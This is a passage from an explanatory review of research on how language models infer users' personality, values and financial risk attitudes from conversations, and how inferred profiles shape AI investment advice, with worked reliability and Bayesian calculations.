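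| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | 20 guided conversations | 0.38 to 0.58 | 62% to 70% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | The same interviews, after training | −0.14 to 0.72 | At most 76% |

### Diaries, chat logs and two-hour interviews

What people say can be informative even without guided questions. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score personality from either daily video diaries or recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The models had no special training, yet their scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better.

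The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* says the study had more than 160 participants and describes the models as often more accurate than friends or family. It adds that the study did not test the models against friends and family, so the comparison must rely on levels of agreement found in earlier research. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* gives figures for such a comparison, but for symptoms of mental illness rather than personality. Models' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who knew the person.

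These results are much better than those of Zhu and colleagues, although none of the models had special training. A plausible explanation is that the participants' words came from different settings. Diaries cover several days, and people who say whatever comes to mind choose their own subjects, while an interview about a stressful event may contain more about the event than about the person. This explanation is untested, since the studies also used different models, questionnaires and instructions.

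Chat logs are closer to the data an assistant has. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) obtained 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat the baseline in several cases but not all. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, as for random guessing, the model was correct 48% of the time.

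*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy was 61% and that longer chat histories improved accuracy. The 61% is hard to judge without knowing how many people were at each level. The article also reports that conscientiousness was difficult to infer, whereas it was the easiest trait to infer in the interviews. The traits a model can infer seem to depend on what people are talking about.

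*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each one. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy* reports that the simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey "85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later", and gives a correlation of 80% for personality.

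The 85% score is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer both times for 80% of the questions, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 85% × 80% = 68% of their answers. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex scored about 70% on the same scale. The interview therefore added around 15 points, and most of the apparent accuracy required no knowledge of the person's own views.

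Park and colleagues also tried simulations based on a short paragraph each participant had written about themselves. These were less accurate than the ones based on interviews. A profile built from a few remarks is closer to one built from that paragraph than to one built from a two-hour interview.

### How evidence accumulates over many remarks

A remark is like one item on a questionnaire, and adding comparable items makes a questionnaire more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

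Reliability of *k* remarks = *k* × ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the reliability of one remark. If ρ is 0.10, ten remarks together have a reliability of 1 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53, and thirty have a reliability of 3 ÷ 3.9, or 0.77. Reliability rises because the trait affects all the remarks in the same direction, while their random quirks tend to cancel out. Thirty weak pieces of evidence can therefore add up to a fairly good measure, slightly more reliable than the average PVQ-RR value scale.

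The formula assumes that the errors in different remarks are unrelated. That assumption fails if the person who left their job mentions the same resignation ten times. If they left because their employer was terrible, all ten remarks are misleading in the same way, and more remarks about the resignation will not correct the mistake.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the trait accounts for 10% of the variation in single remarks, the event under discussion for 40%, and random quirks for the other 50%. The reliability of a set of remarks is then:

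Reliability = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40 ÷ number of events + 0.50 ÷ number of remarks)

| Remarks | Events they concern | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.77 |

In this example, ten remarks about the resignation measure the trait only as reliably as two remarks about separate events, and adding more remarks about the resignation can't raise the reliability above 0.20. But a standard check of the ten remarks' consistency would give 0.91, because half of the variation in each remark comes from things all ten have in common. An assistant that judged its evidence by how well the remarks agreed would therefore be much too confident in its estimate of the trait.

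When Zhu and colleagues gave a model only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations between its trait estimates and self-reports were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they rose to as much as 0.22. The full interviews gave no further improvement and produced the largest errors for several traits, possibly because people spent the later parts on events they had already described. Longer ChatGPT histories, which helped in the study by Cögendez and colleagues, are more likely to cover different days and subjects.

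Short answers also limit what a model can learn from each event. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a paper on a job interview chatbot, reports that low word counts and missing context can make scores less accurate. Designers could therefore have the assistant record which event each remark is about and count separate events rather than mentions.

### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

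A model can score people's personalities consistently without closely matching their own scores. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to score interviews with 50 people three times, shuffling the order of the passages. Agreement between the runs ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 (perfect agreement) for conscientiousness, but the model's conscientiousness scores correlated at only 0.25 with the participants' own scores. Repeated runs reduce the randomness in a model's interpretation but cannot add evidence that the text lacks.

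Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. Three models' neuroticism scores for the interviews agreed at 0.76, but their correlations with self-reported neuroticism were between −0.10 and 0.07. The models evidently relied on the same cues in the text, and those cues had almost nothing to do with how the speakers described themselves. A developer who checked one model against another would have been reassured by the agreement, even though the scores were nearly useless.

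Wright and colleagues found that averaging the scores from seven models gave the best agreement with self-reports. This is consistent with the interview results. Averaging removes errors specific to individual models, which helps when the models are partly right, but it does not remove mistakes they share.

When Zhu and colleagues had the models reason step by step before scoring, agreement between models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34, and accuracy did not consistently improve.

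### Whether a model knows when it is guessing

An assistant could safely ignore its weak inferences if it could tell which ones were weak. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell by asking it to score people's traits and state its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. They used essays by 2,347 psychology students and Twitter messages from 294 people. The table shows the results for Twitter.

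| Trait | Average stated confidence | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Openness | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.66 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o was most confident about the two traits it inferred worst. As Piastra and Catellani gave it fewer messages, the correlations between its scores and people's self-reports fell towards zero, but its confidence stayed fairly high. In the essays, it was more confident when it gave a person a higher score, and the scores it was more confident about were no closer to people's self-reports.

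GPT-4o's openness scores were typically off by about a fifth of the scale. The error was this small only because most participants rated themselves as quite open and GPT-4o gave most of them high scores.

A model may include caveats in its response without scoring cautiously. In the sorority case, GPT-5 mini wrote that recruitment week "strongly shapes behavior and mood" and called its scores provisional, but it still rated the student's extraversion at 4.5. If a profile stored only the score, later answers would use it without the caveats.

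Newer models' stated confidence may be more accurate, and developers can test this by collecting questionnaires from a sample of users, grouping the inferred scores by stated confidence and comparing the errors in each group. If the errors are similar across groups, the assistant should disregard the stated confidence and rely on the error that developers measured for users with similar amounts of text.

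### Accuracy for different groups of users

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some groups. Peters and colleagues compared participants by sex, age, race, education and income, combining all versions of the chatbot. Correlations with self-reports differed significantly in only two of the 25 comparisons. Both were between income groups, for conscientiousness and agreeableness. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.242 among people earning less than $50,000 a year and 0.056 among those earning more. By the median formula, the chatbot would place 57.8% of the lower earners and 51.8% of the higher earners on the correct side of the median.

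With 25 comparisons, one or two would usually appear significant by chance. The groups were also too small to reveal moderate differences, and the researchers call these results preliminary. Earlier work found less even accuracy across groups. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, ChatGPT inferred the traits of 1,000 adults from each person's last 200 Facebook updates. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports, and the correlation was higher for women and younger people on several traits.

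Differences between groups in how far GPT-4 underestimated people were more common, with seven of the 25 comparisons significant. For example, it underestimated conscientiousness by 1.18 points among older participants and 0.87 among younger ones. Weak inference can produce such differences without any prejudice in the model. Older people tend to describe themselves as more conscientious, so a model that gave everyone similar scores would underestimate them more. Developers therefore need to check average errors as well as correlations.

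### What carries over from personality to values

The formulas for shrinkage, the median and repeated remarks apply to values as well as traits. The experimental results carry over less easily, because a chatty style may hint at extraversion whatever the subject, while evidence of how much someone values tradition or security usually appears only when a relevant subject comes up. An assistant that someone uses only for spreadsheets may therefore learn even less about their values than about their personality.

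Some remarks that reveal little about personality may be better evidence of values. Yang and Li showed people a picture of a scene with several characters and asked which one was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which ones they liked most and least. More than 80% of the answers to the first three questions described the speaker directly. Answers about the liked character mostly expressed ideals, and answers about the disliked one mostly expressed moral judgements. Ideals and moral judgements are a poor guide to behaviour, but they are close to what value questionnaires measure.

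The questionnaires also differ in reliability. In Yang and Li's sample, the five trait scores had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.89, compared with an average of 0.70 for the 19 values in the PVQ-RR. A perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.92 with a trait score whose reliability is 0.85, but only about 0.84 with a typical value score. A slightly lower correlation for values would therefore not show that models infer them less well.

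The benefit of asking questions is the least certain to carry over. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, the average correlation nearly quadrupled when the chatbot sought trait information, but Japanese speakers told to discuss their values were barely easier to assess than those who chose their own topics. The chatbot could ask follow-up questions, while the Japanese speakers talked without interruption. To find out whether follow-up questions explain the difference, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that asks about their values or one that only helps with their requests, and compare each group's inferred scores with their PVQ-RR scores.

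## Inferring risk attitudes from talk and from choices

Risk attitudes are harder to infer than personality traits, partly because the established measures often disagree about the same person. There is also less research on them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, considered how AI agents could learn their users' attitudes to risk, and knew of no research on how those attitudes show in natural language. No study since appears to have compared a model's estimates from real users' conversations with the same users' risk questionnaire scores or choices in gambles. The closest evidence comes from role-played interviews, written descriptions of clients and people's explanations of their bets.

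### What users' remarks suggest about risk

Users reveal something about risk in several kinds of remark, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Kind of remark | Example | Obvious reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "I've always been a risk-taker." | Would accept volatile investments | The user is thinking of motorbikes, not money |
| Past decision | "I sold all my shares in March." | Dislikes financial risk | The user needed cash for a house deposit |
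| Reaction to a loss | "My fund is down 12% and I feel sick." | Cannot tolerate losses | Prices fell that morning, and the mood may pass |
| Question | "What's the worst that could happen with this fund?" | Is cautious | The user is about to invest a lot and is checking first |
| Request | "Find me something that pays 12% with no risk." | Refuses all risk | The user doesn't know that high returns usually come with risk |

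Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might infer risk aversion when a user frequently asks about worst cases. The inference is reasonable if the user asks about them in every subject, from flights to medical treatment. A single question about one fund is weak evidence, since a user who asks is probably considering buying it.

Reactions to losses seem more relevant to investment advice than most remarks, but people don't always act on their feelings. A user who says a loss made them feel sick may still keep the fund, and that decision would be better evidence of their risk attitude than the message. Many users sound anxious after a market crash, so an assistant should compare a user's messages with other people's messages from the same week.

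A need for cash differs from the other explanations because it should change the advice. Someone who sold shares to pay the deposit on a house can afford fewer losses until the purchase is complete, so cautious advice would suit them for now. But if the assistant records the sale as a dislike of risk, it will keep giving cautious advice years after the user has bought the house.

### Direct answers to a risk question

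An assistant can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking users how much financial risk they would take, but people do not answer consistently. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, analysed a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same four-option question in 2007 and again in 2009. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer, although the average answer hardly changed. The correlation between the two years' answers was 0.47.

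The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people's attitudes may really have changed. But answers also changed in calmer times. Of the 109 people Frey and colleagues retested after six months, about a third rated their willingness to take financial risks at least two points higher or lower than before on a scale from 0 to 10. Bakshi and colleagues list several possible reasons for such changes, including mood, the framing of the question and what a person read that morning.

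They also apply shrinkage to a single answer, but pull it towards an expected answer for that user instead of towards the average:

Estimated attitude = expected answer + λ × (actual answer − expected answer)

λ = (reliability − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

The expected answer is the one predicted from facts such as the user's age, education, income and wealth. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that those facts explain. In the US survey, reliability was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ was (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 0.33. If a user's answer is one level bolder than expected, the best estimate of their attitude is a third of a level bolder than expected. This estimate treats every change in people's answers between the interviews as noise. If some of those changes reflected real changes in attitude, an answer deserves more weight.

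By the Spearman-Brown formula, three equally good questions would have a combined reliability of 0.73. When a user's answer changes, an assistant can also ask whether they meant to change it. In a scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, one such question let seven language models respond differently to mistaken answers and deliberate changes. However, the scripted clients always knew whether they had meant to change their answer, and real users may not.

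### What a single choice reveals

Choices between gambles avoid vague words such as "bold", but one choice leaves a wide range of possible attitudes. Suppose an assistant asks the job-leaver to imagine choosing between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100, and the job-leaver takes the $40. Under the usual utility formula, the certain amount that is worth as much as the gamble is:

Certain equivalent = $100 × 0.5^(1 ÷ (1 − γ))

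This holds for any γ below 1, and the gamble is worth $40 when γ is about 0.24. If the choice was free of error, the job-leaver's γ must be above 0.24, but the choice sets no upper limit, so the gamble might be worth $39 to them or only 39 cents.

Further questions narrow the range fastest when each one splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. The job-leaver's answers might be:

1. They take a sure $40 over the gamble, so γ is above 0.24.
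2. They prefer the gamble to a sure $20, so γ is below 0.57.
3. They take a sure $30 over the gamble, so γ is above 0.42.

These three answers place γ between 0.42 and 0.57, which means that the gamble is worth between $20 and $30 to the job-leaver.

### Allowing for mistakes

The calculation above breaks down if any of the answers was a slip, a misreading or a whim. A choice model with error therefore replaces the firm limits with probabilities:

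Chance of taking the sure amount = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(sure amount − certain equivalent) ÷ *s*))

Here *s* measures, in dollars, how error-prone the person is. When *s* is close to zero, the person almost always picks the option they value more. When *s* is $10, someone who values the gamble at $50 still takes a sure $40 about 27% of the time.

Suppose that *s* is $10 and that the job-leaver's γ has one of four values, all equally likely at first. After each answer, the assistant multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a person with that γ would give that answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. This procedure is Bayes' rule. (Because of rounding, two rows in the table add up to 101%.)

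| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble to the person | $50 | $40 | $25 | $6 |
| Probability before any questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After they take a sure $40 | 11% | 20% | 32% | 38% |
| After they refuse a sure $20 | 18% | 32% | 36% | 14% |
| After they take a sure $30 | 5% | 19% | 49% | 28% |

If people never made mistakes, the three answers would rule out every value except 0.5. Once the model allows for mistakes, the probability that the value is 0.5 is slightly below one half. If the assistant asked three more questions like these and got the same pattern of answers, that probability would rise to 68%. A question that offers a sure $90 would be a bad choice, because all four kinds of people would take the money at least 98% of the time, and that answer would barely change the probabilities.

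The assistant also has to estimate *s*, because a value that is too low makes a careless answer look like firm evidence. This is hard to do from three answers. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) fits a similar formula to many people's choices at once, which gives more precise estimates for each individual than older methods do. Each person's estimate draws partly on what is typical of the group, so one odd answer affects it less.

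Even a precise γ would describe only how someone chooses between gambles like these, which is a poor guide to their other risky decisions.

### Choices outside the laboratory

Users make many risky choices without prompting, but the assistant seldom knows what odds they had in mind. Suppose a user pays $60 to insure a $300 plane ticket. If they think there is a 10% chance of cancelling, the insurance covers an average loss of only $30, so buying it suggests caution. If they think the chance is 30%, the average loss is $90, and even someone indifferent to risk would buy it. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users may not have looked at the alternatives that the software treats as rejected. Someone who books the first flight on a list may never have seen the tenth, so the booking doesn't show that they prefer the first.

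*Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied a choice model with error to investing. Ten people made a series of purchases from ten real stocks in a simulation covering 30 days. The researchers assumed that people judged each stock by its recent return, minus one penalty for volatility and another for its largest recent fall. They then looked for the two penalties that best explained each person's purchases.

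Financial experts described the resulting attitudes in words, and participants rated the descriptions of themselves 7.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. This is weak support, because people tend to accept general descriptions of themselves. Showing participants someone else's description as well would have been a better test. The method also assumes that everyone is equally error-prone, so a person who buys carelessly can look less bothered by volatility than they are.

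Wang and colleagues generated conversations from participants' questionnaires and purchases instead of recording real conversations about investing, so their work can't show how well a model infers risk attitudes from real talk. It does show a danger of learning from past choices. When seven models ranked stocks for these investors, two matched the investors' estimated attitudes less closely after reading the earlier conversations. The researchers think these two models imitated the investors' erratic purchases instead of working out what the investors wanted.

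### The reasons people give for a bet

An explanation can make a choice easier to interpret. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, in *The Anatomy of Risky Choice*, had 86 people make 20 risky choices and write down their reasons after each one. A language model then searched the explanations for nearly 50 possible reasons, which included focusing on the best possible outcome and avoiding a big loss (TU Dresden, *New TUD study*, 2026).

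According to the project's journal article, *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), the reasons the model identified agreed with people's choices in 95% of trials. But the reasons depended more on the choice people faced than on who was choosing.

This is a problem for user profiles. Suppose the job-leaver explains choosing the sure $40 by writing, "I didn't want to end up with nothing." The gamble had a 50% chance of paying nothing, so many people would give that reason. If the worst outcome had been $30, the same person might have talked about the top prize. An assistant would need explanations of several different kinds of decision before it could treat any reason as typical of the user.

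People can also explain a decision while they are making it. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* pairs 44,038 risky choices with transcripts of people thinking aloud, and reports that language models using these transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models. Some of that advantage may come from people announcing their decision as they think. An assistant predicting how a user will react to a market crash next year would not have such a transcript.

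### A role-played test of an AI adviser

Takayanagi and colleagues tested the whole advice process, from learning what an investor wants to helping them compare stocks. They recruited 64 people at a university and obtained valid data from 60. Each participant read a 150- to 200-word story about one of three invented investors and answered the adviser's questions as that investor, not as themselves. They then repeated the exercise with a second version of the adviser. Every story implied three investment preferences, such as wanting regular dividends.

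The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For comparison, a human financial expert interviewed three participants for each investor. Takayanagi and colleagues counted how many of the three preferences each interview captured. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Investor | Human expert | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, interested in healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, wants steady income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
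| Risk-taking, buys undervalued companies | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The expert's scores are rough because they cover only nine preferences, three in each of three interviews, so a score of 0.89 means eight out of nine correct. The gap for the risk-taking investor is still large, and the AI adviser did little better there than guessing.

The preferences were based on characteristics such as industry, type of stock and dividends, and the errors partly reflected confusion about these, so the 0.53 does not necessarily mean that the adviser misjudged investors' appetite for risk. Some participants mixed up growth stocks, which investors buy for fast expansion, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. Others confused cyclical companies, whose profits follow the economy, with non-cyclical ones. The adviser also invented preferences, especially when participants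 were unsure or contradicted themselves.

Participants then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared these rankings with one based on a financial expert's view of how well each stock suited the invented investor. They counted the first stage as successful if it had captured more than half of the preferences.

| Adviser | Average correlation with the expert's ranking |
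|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.110 |
| Personalised, all participants | 0.310 |
| Personalised, preferences captured successfully | 0.481 |
| Personalised, preferences not captured | −0.228 |

The last row suggests that a wrong profile is worse than none, and Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that it makes the adviser direct people to the wrong stocks. Another possible explanation is that participants who confused growth stocks with value stocks misled the adviser in the first stage, then ranked the stocks badly for the same reason. Also, judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the 29 participants who tried this adviser are in the last row. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving the adviser a correct or an incorrect profile.

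Participants barely noticed whether the advice was personalised. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser's understanding of their needs at 5.76 without personalisation and 5.72 with it. Of the seven qualities they rated, only providing financial knowledge scored significantly higher for the personalised adviser.

Participants in another group were more willing to use a cheerful, extroverted personalised adviser than a conscientious one, even though their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted one (0.122 against 0.26). Developers therefore can't rely on user satisfaction as evidence that a profile is right.

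Role-play limits what the experiment can show about risk attitudes. The participants had no savings at stake, and the preferences the adviser was trying to recover came from a story the participants had just read. Real investors know their own circumstances better, but they may not have settled preferences to report. Current models are far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and would probably invent fewer preferences, but they would still have to notice when a user had confused two kinds of stock and explain the difference before recording an answer.

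### Chatbots compared with bankers

The task in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?* (Hens and Nordlie, 2024) was easier because the clients' circumstances and wishes were already written down. About 48 bankers from one Swiss bank read ten client descriptions and scored each client from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored the same clients 16 times each in October and November 2023. Hens and Nordlie asked the chatbots for the client's "possibility to take risk", which could mean willingness, capacity or both.

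ChatGPT's average score differed significantly from the bankers' for four of the ten clients, and Bard's did for two. The bankers also disagreed among themselves, and gave two clients every score from 1 to 5. Those two clients' scores could depend more on which banker rated them than on whether a banker or a chatbot did.

To judge how much the differences mattered, Hens and Nordlie turned each score into a portfolio, from no stocks at a score of 1 to all stocks at 5. They assumed that the bankers' average score was right for each client. On that assumption, a chatbot's typical error cost the client the equivalent of about 0.1% in returns, while private banking advice in Switzerland usually costs about 1%. The worst single score, from Bard, cost 3.12%.

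The chatbots and the bankers differed most over a 23-year-old student with 50,000 Swiss francs who wanted to put about 80,000 into a start-up after graduating. The student was willing to take risks with the money, and both chatbots gave an average score of 4.4, which means about 85% in stocks. The bankers' average was 3.2, or about 55%. Some bankers may have thought the student could not afford a large loss so soon before needing the money. If so, the chatbots gave too much weight to the student's willingness to take risks and too little to the student's capacity to bear losses.

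The University of Zurich's *Study* (2025), a summary of the research, adds that the chatbots often relied on general rules and missed details about particular clients. Both chatbots are now well out of date, so newer models may do better. But the comparison would have the same weakness with any model, because it used bankers' opinions as the benchmark and had no questionnaire or gamble scores from the clients.

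### Guessing from age and sex

An assistant that has seen few of a user's choices may fall back on what it knows about similar people. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested how models do this. One model wrote 400 descriptions of imaginary investors, half men and half women. Two small models then labelled each investor as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse.

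| Model | Women labelled risk-averse | Men labelled risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 90.0% | 16.0% |

Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with research finding that women are more risk-averse on average. The direction may be right, but the difference is implausibly large. Llama's percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.71 between an investor's sex and the risk-averse label, so sex alone would account for about half of the variation in that label. In the US survey that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, age, education, income and wealth together explained only 21% of the variation in people's answers.

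The descriptions may have caused some of the gap, since the model that wrote them could have given the men bolder jobs and hobbies. Changing only the names and pronouns would show how much the labels depended on sex itself. The format of the question also mattered, since the differences between men and women almost disappeared when the same models played the investors and chose between gambles and sure amounts.

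Liu and colleagues then used labels from the first kind of test to train the models to express a suitable risk attitude for each investor. This could make stereotyping worse, because the training treats each label as correct even if it reflects only the person's sex or age.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices two ChatGPT models predicted people would make between lotteries with the choices those people actually made. The researchers gave the models demographic details of each person, drawn from samples in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models predicted more risk aversion than the people showed. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, so a user's language could affect the risk attitude an assistant assigns to them.

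Stereotyping can do harm even when the group average is accurate. A woman who writes that she left a safe job and never regretted it might receive more cautious advice than a man who writes the same words. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the possibility that it is better to overestimate a user's caution than to underestimate it. That may be true of money the user needs next year, but someone who holds too little in stocks for thirty years will probably retire with less. Developers can check for stereotyping by changing only the sex in a user's profile and comparing the inferred scores.

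Group averages have a legitimate use. The formula for λ starts from the average answer of similar people and then moves towards the user's own answer. The danger is exaggerating the differences between groups, or keeping the starting estimate after the user has provided better evidence.

### What suitability rules require advisers to establish

Regulated financial advisers have to know much more about a client than their risk attitude. Under Article 25 of MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice must obtain the necessary information about three things:

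- the client's knowledge and experience of the relevant kind of investment
- their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses
- their investment objectives, including their risk tolerance

In the United States, Rule 2111 of FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, has a longer list: the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Since 2020, a separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, has applied to most brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors, and its list is much the same. Wang and colleagues designed their investor questionnaire around Article 25 and Rule 2111.

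The job-leaver's remark is relevant to two of these items, risk tolerance and financial situation, but doesn't establish either. It doesn't indicate whether they have debts, when they will need their savings or whether they have ever owned a stock. Some of this might turn up elsewhere in their chats, but asking them directly would reveal most of it in a minute or two.

Passive inference may be more useful for finding the contradictions that ESMA wants firms to resolve with the client than for producing risk scores. For example, a client who says they could accept a 30% loss might have written in a panic last month when their fund fell 12%.

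## What happens when an assistant acts on the profile

After an assistant's software adds a profile to the user's request, the model has to balance the request, the profile and its own tendencies from training. It also has to select which profile entries are relevant, often without information about how strong the evidence for each one is.

Suppose the user who left a safe job asks how to invest their savings, and their profile includes "comfortable with risk" and "puts family first". The first entry could lead the model to recommend more stocks, leave cash off the list of options or praise the user's boldness. The second should lead it to ask about dependants, but may have no effect.

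### Answers written in the user's voice

Yun and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions as their 20 participants would. Two questions were the same for everyone: what the wealthy owe society, and whether community bonds matter more than individual freedom. Each participant also wrote three questions they would ask a potential friend. They rated four AI-written answers to each of the five questions from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing what each answer was based on.

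| Basis for the answer | All five questions | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire scores | 73% | 72% |
| Random values | 51% | 54% |
| Opposite values | 35% | 25% |

The percentages are average ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100%. A score of 77% means an average rating of about 4.9 out of 6, not that participants accepted 77% of the answers. Some participants gave the random-value answers middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

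Random values are also an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with answers based on the average person's values would have better shown how much using the individual's own values improved the model's answers.

The ratings combine tone and substance because people in pilot tests judged the two together. The chat history given to the model contained participants' favourite phrases and personal details, such as one woman's fear of heights, while the questionnaire gave it only 19 numbers. Wording may therefore explain why the chat-based answers scored four points higher than the questionnaire-based ones. On the question about wealth, the chat-based answers scored slightly lower.

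Imitating a user is also different from advising them. If the user who left their job asks whether to put all their savings into one company, an assistant that imitates them might just repeat the enthusiasm behind the question.

### When one entry decides the advice

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models use a client's whole profile when giving investment advice. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, so older clients were no more likely to be rich than younger ones. Four GPT models each read the profiles and divided every client's money among products from a list of 20.

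The researchers then trained simpler statistical models to predict these allocations from the clients' characteristics and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. The table shows the contribution of stated risk tolerance.

| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
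| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Below 30% |

Stated risk tolerance had the largest influence on stock allocations in all four models. Age and time horizon usually had much less influence, and income had very little. Two clients who call themselves aggressive could therefore receive similar portfolios even if one needs the money in three years and the other in thirty. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely across factors, and its cash allocations depended most on the client's liquid assets (money that is easy to access).

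Making the models search the web for current rates and market conditions helped unevenly. For GPT-4o, the contribution of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% for cash, but only from 88% to 81% for stocks. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it rose from 54% to 63% for stocks. Searching also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

These percentages depend partly on the choice of clients. Ross and Lo spread their clients evenly from conservative to aggressive, and risk tolerance would explain less if most were moderate. There is also no agreement on how much risk tolerance should count. Ross and Lo cite a study of 32 models by Fieberg and others, who found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. Even so, it is hard to defend advice that barely responds to when the client needs the money or how much they can afford to lose.

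This is a particular problem for inferred profiles, because the most influential entry may have the weakest evidence. If an assistant wrongly infers "aggressive" from the remark about the job, much of that error will carry through to the share of savings it recommends putting in stocks. A single recommendation is unlikely to reveal the problem, since a model can mention a client's age without giving it any weight. Developers can test for it by changing one fact at a time, such as the time horizon, and checking whether the advice changes enough.

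### The model's own attitude to risk

Advice can also reflect the model's own attitude to risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently patients needed treatment, and choosing investments. They first asked how risky each situation seemed and then how to act, which let them separate risk attitude from risk perception.

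Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, so a model that relied on its own attitude would suit some users badly.

Sun and colleagues tested the models' own choices, not their advice. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) came closer to testing how models use a profile. They asked three older models to answer an investor questionnaire as various kinds of people, 100 times for each. Higher scores mean greater risk tolerance.

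| Who the model answered as | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| A risk-averse person | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| A risk-seeking person | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Someone with below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Someone with above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The description of the person usually mattered more than the choice of model, so a clear entry about risk can largely override a model's default. The default matters most when the profile contains nothing about risk. The models also made assumptions about things the description left out. For example, all three gave wealthier people much higher scores, although the description did not mention their attitude to risk.

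Models can also respond differently to the same label. When Gemini answered as a risk-seeking person, its time-horizon score fell from 18 to 10, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 16.9 to 17.8. The entry "comfortable with risk" might therefore lead one model to treat the job-leaver as wanting quick gains and another to treat them as investing for decades.

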